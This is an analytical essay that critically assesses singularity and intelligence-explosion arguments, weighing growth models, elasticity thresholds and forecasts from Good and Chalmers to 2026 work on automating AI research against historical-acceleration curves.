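# Critical assessments of singularity claims: the evidence for rapid recursive self-improvement and the weak points in the arguments

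## What singularity claims say, and the terms needed to test them

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes too fast to forecast. In most versions, progress speeds up, perhaps enormously, once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help design better AI systems. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, but writers on technology differ on whether they mean anything infinite. They also use the word for three separate ideas, which are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion, and evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

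In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) sets out the idea of accelerating change. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies better tools for the next and so progress speeds up. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and cited long-run curves of computer performance in support. His Singularity is change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", though he says growth rates stay finite. It would look like a rupture to present-day humans, but he expects humans to merge with their machines and so keep up. In his account, many technologies advance one another, so the idea does not depend on a machine that designs its successor.

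In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge described the singularity as a prediction horizon, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be intelligence greater than human, which might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil rejects the horizon because he thinks people can already say meaningful things about what lies beyond it. Their disagreement is more about what people can know than about the speed of change, since a quantity that reliably doubled every month would grow very fast but be easy to forecast.

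The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later developed the argument at length.

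*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as an end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives that process. This fits Good and Vinge reasonably well but Kurzweil badly, because his curves begin long before there was any AI to improve itself. A century of cheaper computing does not show that automated researchers would speed one another up, and an explosion could equally well follow a century of unremarkable progress.

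### Five claims inside the explosion

Good's argument gets from "could design" to "unquestionably" very quickly. There are at least five claims in it, and a person can accept some while rejecting others:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. When they do it, AI progress speeds up.
3. The speed-up feeds itself: faster progress yields AI that accelerates research again, by enough to keep the acceleration going.
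4. This lasts long enough to matter.
5. The resulting capability is broad, and extends well beyond AI research.

AI might match human researchers without speeding up progress much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count research as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that slow adoption or regulation could still keep people doing the research. Research also requires more than thinking, so a laboratory already waiting for computing time to test its ideas gains little from having more of them.

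Faster progress does not necessarily compound either. If AI tools double every researcher's output but later versions add nothing further, the laboratory works at twice its old speed, which is commercially valuable but not an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the boundary at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain. Similarly, an epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average. The boundary is not a particular level of intelligence, since a very able system could fall short of it if the remaining problems were hard enough.

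Even a self-reinforcing acceleration may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the training process but not another. If two procedures each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that procedure's share almost to zero roughly halves the total. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, however much AI improves that procedure.

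Breadth is the claim that people most often assume without argument. The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve AI. Those could improve quickly on tasks with an automatic check, such as making a program run faster, while abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve more slowly. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can verify, and that this gain doesn't show the models are advancing in the other ways that exponential self-improvement would require. The argument doesn't settle how much skill at one kind of task transfers to others, and some transfer seems likely.

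### Stocks, flows and elasticities

Whether a speed-up feeds itself is a quantitative question, and stating it requires four terms. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which the stock changes, like the litres per minute from the tap. In models of AI progress, the usual stock is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. One simple gauge is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which Cunningham and colleagues report fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The flow is the improvement researchers add each month or year.

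A feedback loop exists when the stock affects its own flow. Most technologies have one (people use computers to design computers), so the existence of a loop is weak evidence for a singularity. The loop's strength matters more. Elasticity measures this strength as the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs unchanged. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5.

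The dividing line is an elasticity of 1. A growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, so when the stock doubles, the flow has to double as well just to keep the growth rate where it was. The simplest equation with this property is $dA/dt = kA^{\varepsilon}$, where $A$ is the stock, $dA/dt$ the flow, $k$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the elasticity. Take three quantities that obey it, each of which needs two years to double for the first time:

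| Elasticity | Growth rate as the stock gets larger | Years to reach 2× | 4× | 16× | 1,024× | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 2 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 150 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | Stays constant | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | Exponential |
| 2 | Rises | 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.996 | Singular: infinite at 4 years |

With an elasticity of 0.5, there is feedback and the quantity never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With an elasticity of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes an example of this from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. Doubling the computers' speed doubles the researchers' speed, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three,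 and the whole infinite series adds up to four years.

People often call any steep rise "exponential", which obscures the difference between the table's last two rows. An exponential curve has a finite value on every future date, whereas singular growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Some growth outpaces every exponential yet remains finite on every date. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth year. Ord shows that growth of this kind follows from $dA/dt = kA\log A$, where the elasticity always stays above 1 but falls towards it. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself indefinitely without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

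Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers typically think that some limit will take over first, but that a curve going to infinity in finite time might still fit a long stretch of growth, much as an exponential fits the early part of an S-shaped curve. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing ever better AI, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". One person could sensibly call the first impossible and the second likely. It is more useful to define an intelligence explosion as a very rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI, whether or not any equation for it reaches infinity.

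### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Good treated a machine's ability to design better machines as enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute exactly this step. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, and they trace two routes from the stock of algorithmic efficiency back to its flow. The direct route is that existing methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI itself: better algorithms give more capable AI, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The strength of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it, which gives the condition

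$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{efficiency}\to\text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\to\text{improvements}} > 1$$

In an invented example, the direct elasticity is 0.2, a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. This would happen even if the laboratory had replaced all its human researchers, unless it bought more computing power. If the 0.5 were 1.2 instead, the total would be 1.16, enough for acceleration. AI that only assisted a fixed number of human researchers could also, in principle, push the total past 1.

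Authors use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord applies it very broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all the work and to loops that quickly fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses it broadly, for AI helping with its own research and development, and notes that "self" means only that the process refers back to itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Zhang and colleagues follow the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, in requiring that a system improve its capacity to improve and not just its performance on tasks. They find no deployed system that convincingly does so. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which maps 1,250 recent papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement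 from the open-ended kind.

These definitions classify the same fact differently. Anthropic claims that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's merged code, a figure that Salvaggio discusses. This is recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition but not by Favaro and Clark's, and the figure alone is not enough to tell whether it meets Yudkowsky's. The most neutral definition is AI improving the process that produces AI, so that each improvement helps to make the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can form this loop together, so it need not consist of one program rewriting its own code. The paper also warns that AI doing a growing share of the labour does not show that the process is sustained.

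### Measured, inferred, speculated

Nobody can measure the elasticities directly, so it matters how each estimate was produced. A finding is *measured* when someone observed, counted, timed or surveyed the thing in question. It is *inferred from a model* when it comes from equations that combine measurements with assumptions, and would change if the assumptions did. It is *speculated* when it rests on analogy or judgement and no data yet constrain it, as with Vinge's comparison between the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the rise of humankind. Speculation may still turn out to be correct. Measurements may mislead when they are taken as evidence of something else. For example, engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up measure what the engineers believe, which may differ from the actual speedup.

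A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues involves measurement, inference and speculation. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. This figure is measured, but it is a self-report, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They spread the fourfold gain over 16 points of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. From this they infer a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Their model needs about 15 per cent per point for self-sustaining acceleration. That threshold is also inferred, and it depends partly on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. They see evidence that the gain per point is rising, and their model does not rule out its crossing the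 threshold in the near future, but any date for that would be speculation.

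## The case for an intelligence explosion

Most later defenders of an intelligence explosion have been filling in the steps that Good skipped. The kind of machine they have in mind has also changed. Good imagined one cleverer than any human, but the version that a group of prominent AI researchers defended in September 2026 needs only AI systems that match human researchers, provided a company can run millions of them.

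### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

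1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. His conclusion is milder than the word "explosion" suggests, because a steady climb to superintelligence over several decades would make it true.

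Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest in building the systems, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers keeps the category narrow because the argument would prove almost nothing if a defeater were whatever prevents a singularity. But he admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. This ambiguity matters more now than in 2010, since a shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons for doubting an explosion. If that shortage counts as a defeater, it could prevent an explosion without proving Chalmers wrong.

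Chalmers supports the first premise with brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose hold that no computer can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. Other philosophers say that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind, but Chalmers answers that his argument requires only the behaviour.

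The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers expects them to use an "extendible method", one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible in this sense, unlike human reproduction, and developers have been extending it for years with more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

Premise 3, the difficult one, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it is also 10 per cent better at designing intelligent systems. It can therefore build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After 73 such generations, intelligence has risen a thousandfold, assuming it makes sense to multiply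 intelligence in this way.

Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or it might be a poor guide to skill at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation would then improve on the last, but even an infinite number of them would end up only about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thinks larger returns are more likely, because a fairly small difference in ability can make an enormous difference in results. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this is one hand-picked example, and it compares two people within a single generation, so it is weak evidence about whether returns would hold up over dozens of generations.

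The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. At two years each, 73 generations would take 146 years. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" of the kind Solomonoff imagined. He treats the two as logically independent but notes that they combine well. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations fit into Solomonoff's four years. He accepts that physical limits would prevent this. Ord has since shown that growth can be singular only if the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero.

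Another of Chalmers's footnotes credits Solomonoff with a further idea, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The present case relies on it heavily.

### Returns on intelligence

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), tried to say what would determine the speed. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ improves as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort that each further unit of improvement takes.

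The ratio is close to a definition, and a sceptic can accept it. Bostrom's case depends on his claims about the two quantities. He expects optimisation power to rise, at first because a promising system attracts people and money, and later because the system does more of the work itself. After what he calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Recalcitrance is harder to predict, but he gives reasons why it might be low. A single missing insight might be holding back a system whose other parts are ready, or a machine that had just learned to read well might quickly absorb a vast stock of human writing.

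Bostrom describes a model in which a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports this model and argues that such growth assumptions lack support. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the real takeoff would take between minutes and years. The model's figures fit an equation in which the system's own effort is proportional to its intelligence and starts out equal to outside effort, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant and nothing else changes, the thousandfold gain takes more than 13 years. Nearly all of the model's speed therefore comes from assuming that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, which Bostrom supports by describing plausible ways it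 could happen.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and he looked for historical evidence about those returns. Thinking can produce faster computers, larger artificial brains or better algorithms, and these produce more thinking. If each round of reinvestment yields enough to make the next round bigger, the result is an intelligence explosion.

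Yudkowsky's most interesting evidence is human evolution. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over the past few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have favoured more of it only while the benefit outweighed the energy used. Natural selection worked by the same blind variation and survival throughout, yet later improvements don't seem to have taken vastly longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky infers that returns on better brains did not fall off steeply between ape-like ancestors and modern humans. If a process that never improved could produce steady gains, then one that improved along with its products should produce accelerating gains.

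This is a decent reason to doubt that intelligence reaches a limit near the human level, but it is weaker support for an explosion. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, and a larger brain might help its owner do that by handling rivals and allies better, without making it any better at designing brains. Much of the human advantage over other apes also comes from language and accumulated culture, which may have been a one-off gain. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He also examined computer chess and progress in computer chips, and proposed that people on each side write down the return curves they believe in and check them against history.

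### Millions of ordinary researchers

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised a version of the argument that does not require a superhuman designer, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that once AI could do the work of the few hundred researchers and engineers then at a leading laboratory, the laboratory could run more than 100,000 times as many automated researchers, day and night. They would only need to speed up an existing trend. Better algorithms were adding about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers could probably achieve ten years of these gains (five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000) in less than a year.

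Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some of them work for companies trying to automate AI research, which gives them inside knowledge and a stake in the subject. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

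In the mechanism they describe, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. According to the paper, this loop may differ from those in earlier technologies because AI substitutes for humans on a growing share of the tasks, so each software advance speeds up more of the process.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's day of work. They put daily output at about 10 trillion tokens. For a day of work they use about 500,000, the average that models generated in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The result is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold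 error in either direction, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI will use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers. Even with generous corrections for these assumptions, the workforce would be huge, but it is less clear how much it would achieve. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case and say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is likely true, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would speed up progress by a similar amount. Shortages of other resources could hold them back, just as extra cooks in a restaurant would soon have to wait for ovens.

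They also expect the workforce to grow quickly after full automation. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, although this is partly due to cheaper hardware. At those rates, the same money would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers after eight months to about two years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

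### How fast, and how sure

Whether all this labour would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues measure this by the return to research, $r$, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three fields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

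The average of the central estimates for the three fields corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.39 in the equation $dA/dt = kA^{\varepsilon}$, well above the dividing line of 1. At that elasticity, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

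The tenfold result is conditional and should not be read as a forecast. Chan and colleagues say it holds if $r$ stays where it is and no other bottleneck appears. By the tenfold point, software quality would have improved more than 300-fold, and they concede that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much software can improve before it does. The same arithmetic reaches infinity at about 19 months, two months after the tenfold point. They say their equations break down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

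They have less to go on for the other things that might slow an explosion down:

| Possible obstacle | Why progress might get past it | What Chan and colleagues say they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better | Whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion |
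| Training data | In mathematics and coding, models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check | How far the method extends to fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and costs more |
| Tasks that resist automation | One economic model, covering hardware as well as software, shows that fast enough automation could in principle outrun them | Which tasks these will be, and how much they will hold back the rest |
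| Slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more | Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods shorten training | How far such workarounds can go |

The paper therefore concludes only that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion, "consistent with the existing evidence". That evidence is so thin that it is also consistent with no explosion, and the paper does not estimate the probability of one. Relying on modelling by Cunningham and colleagues, it says that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Its firmest claim is that the stakes are high enough to justify preparing.

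Clark (2026), one of its authors, had made a bolder forecast a few months earlier in *Automating AI Research*. He put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement, and he described this as a reluctant view. But the forecast is about automation, which could happen even with an $r$ below 1.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

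The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) is more confident still in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Early in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and thought it possible as early as 2027. He cites signs that AI is already speeding up AI research, including an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR, but developments in mathematics seem to have influenced him most.

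By Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition in 2024, and could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. During 2026 they went from solving open problems that perhaps no human had seriously tried to solving, according to OpenAI, a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research could progress the same way, because it too consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers.

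Toby Ord had pointed out that AI systems were getting good at proofs while showing very little sign that they could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite lesson, because the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argues that the gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often valuable for the theory it leads to, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields should help a lot with that. His example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017, since many already knew its central idea, attention.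 A well-read and tireless system might have combined the necessary ideas sooner, although it is much easier to see which ideas mattered after someone has combined them.

Even if AI research is as checkable as mathematics, checking its results takes much more time and computing power. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computation, but testing a new training recipe requires training a model with it. A recipe that helps a small model also may not help a large one.

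Patel answered some of his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, who uses AI at work every day, had written that he was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel agreed that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything, but he thinks that making progress in AI research is a narrow skill with general consequences. GPT-6 can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. He argues that if automated researchers could make an equally large improvement in a single year, they would produce broadly capable systems despite being specialists themselves. This is his answer to the worry, which Salvaggio shares, that models are improving mainly on problems a computer can grade.

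Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers must define a metric before they can improve it. In her view, most of the work of making general AI is turning vague concepts into goals that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, researchers can measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. For general intelligence, they could test how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on old texts could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods work on tasks other than the ones they were invented for. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, but it is also good at generating images.

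Wu also thought that Patel had passed over the difficulty of obtaining the right data. Patel had new evidence on this from a comparison he made with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, of public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. If so, AI that can do their jobs can also improve the data. This is a good answer for pre-training, but a less complete answer to Wu, whose hardest cases are abilities that nobody yet knows how to write a test for.

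### The premises with the least support

The 2026 version of the argument keeps the proportionality thesis, now as an equation. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of AI software. This is reasonable when the software becomes more efficient to run, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. When the software becomes more capable instead, it is unclear how many extra researchers a smarter one is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of $r$ measure how efficiently developers can train a model of given ability, which is the case where the assumption is in doubt. The error could go either way. Even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, they point out, in which case capability gains would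 be worth more than they assume.

The explosion also depends on returns staying high while computing power stays roughly constant, but the estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. The transformer, for instance, has a large advantage over older designs when developers train with a lot of computing power and a fairly small one when they train with little. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their values of $r$ too high for a world in which only the software improves. Yudkowsky's fossil evidence and Patel's theorems don't show how much a laboratory gains from more researchers when it has no more computers.

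Patel's case also depends on the premise that progress on measurable proxies produces every other kind of ability. The transformer is an encouraging precedent, and so are the reasoning models, which developers first trained on mathematics and simple coding and then found useful elsewhere. But in both cases human researchers chose the direction and noticed what had carried over.

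## The case from accelerating history

The arguments from Good to Patel depend on what AI could do for AI research. An older kind of argument, which has no premise about AI, starts from the observation that the major steps in the history of life and of human societies have come faster and faster. If this continues, the gaps between them will shrink to almost nothing within a few decades. Kurzweil made the argument famous, and the AI researcher Alexey Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity*, tried to separate what the evidence supports from what people merely hope for or fear. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, reprinted his survey alongside essays by advocates and sceptics.

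Potapov expects a singularity of a kind, though he rejects a literal infinity. He complains that enthusiasts assert all their beliefs at once, as if the beliefs supported one another, which lets critics attack the weakest and dismiss the rest. He wants to show that the case for a singularity would survive even if superhuman AI turned out to be impossible.

### New levels of control

Potapov builds on the theory of metasystem transitions, which Valentin Turchin set out in a 1977 book on the evolution of control systems. In a metasystem transition, a new system appears that controls existing systems by choosing between their states or between copies of them. Turchin's sequence starts with organisms that can move. Control of movement is irritability, the ability to react to a stimulus. Control of irritability gives simple reflexes, control of reflexes gives learned associations, control of associations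 gives thought, and control of thought gives culture. Potapov suggests that the internet is similarly a metasystem over computers.

The theory contains no dates. For those Potapov turns to Kurzweil, who had collected 15 lists of key events in evolution and history. He counts two patterns as known:

- Systems at a given level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity, at least until the next transition.
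- From one transition to the next, the waiting time shrinks geometrically and the growth rate rises geometrically.

His example is that neurons in nervous systems and transistors in computers have both multiplied exponentially, and that transistors doubled much faster. This is true, but two growth rates show only that one is higher than the other. The argument depends most on evidence that waiting times have steadily shrunk, and that evidence comes from the lists of events.

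Geometric shrinkage means that each interval is a fixed fraction of the last. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of his own and calculated that each interval was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Suppose the first interval lasts 100 years. The next four last about 37.5, 14.0, 5.3 and 2.0 years, so five intervals take 158.7 years. All the later ones together, however many there are, take only another 1.2 years, because the whole infinite series adds up to

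$$\frac{100}{1 - 1/2.67} \approx 159.9 \text{ years}$$

Solomonoff's self-improving computers followed the same arithmetic, with each interval half as long as the one before. The result depends on the fraction staying fixed. If no transition could take less than a year, perhaps because a new technology needs that long to spread, the intervals would stop shrinking at one year and there would be no singularity.

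Potapov accepts that nothing physical becomes infinite and thinks growth will probably follow an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, but he argues that this hardly matters to people living on the steep part. In 2018 he saw no sign that the flattening had begun. If it is still a few decades off, he argues, the most advanced systems will by then be far more complex than any that exist now, an outcome he calls an "Essential Singularity". He predicts that another metasystem transition will probably occur and that the complexity of the resulting system will double in less than half a year. He presents this as testable, but he gives no date for the transition and no unit for measuring complexity, so it's hard to know what evidence would refute it.

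Potapov also lists four misconceptions. One is treating the infinite point on the curve as a real event. Another is defining the singularity as the end of human affairs as we know them, since by that definition it may already have happened. A third is the belief that people can choose to stop the process. Governments and companies can speed up or slow down particular technologies, but Potapov finds it hard to imagine every country banning all of the relevant ones.

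The fourth misconception is to equate the singularity with artificial superintelligence. Genetic engineering might instead produce cleverer people who then do better genetic research, or people and computers might keep improving each other. Potapov expects AI to come first, because genetically modified children take years to grow up, whereas an AI system that understood its own design could extend itself much sooner. But he says this belief might be false and keeps it out of his main argument. Progress in AI therefore does little to confirm that argument, which depends almost entirely on the historical curve.

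### Kurzweil's curve and Korotayev's refit

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted milestones on a graph called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. In some versions both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. In those versions, the points fall close to a straight line from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. One version uses 27 milestones from a list by the physicist Theodore Modis.

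Kurzweil calls this trend exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that he misread his own graph. Korotayev followed Panov in plotting the number of milestones per year instead of the years between milestones, and found that Modis's list fits a hyperbola:

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

Here $t$ is the year and $y$ is the rate of milestones. The wait for the next milestone is always about half the time remaining until 2029. Milestones came about once a millennium 2,000 years before that date, and about once a century in 1829, with 200 years left. The rate becomes infinite in 2029, so the growth is singular rather than exponential. Kurzweil had set his own date, 2045, by projecting computing power.

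Korotayev then fitted the same kind of equation to Panov's list and got almost the same curve, which reaches infinity in 2027. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already found a similar hyperbola in world population in 1960, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Despite this agreement, Korotayev interprets the date as a turning point, around which a very long acceleration gives way to a slowdown rather than an explosion. His precedent is population, which followed the hyperbola until the early 1970s and then began to diverge as birth rates fell. International Business Times UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says population fell behind the curve in about 1993. On either date, the curve stopped fitting decades before it was supposed to reach infinity. Von Foerster had not expected an infinite population either, and Canal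 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes his date as the limit of the model.

Korotayev believes that technological development has started to slow in the same way, and he cites research on falling rates of innovation and economic growth. Potapov, writing in the same year about much the same history, saw no slowdown. If researchers cannot tell from the curve whether the acceleration has already ended, the curve is a poor guide to the next twenty years.

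### How much a good fit proves

Korotayev's equations account for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in each list, but he admits to "lots of complaints" about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events.

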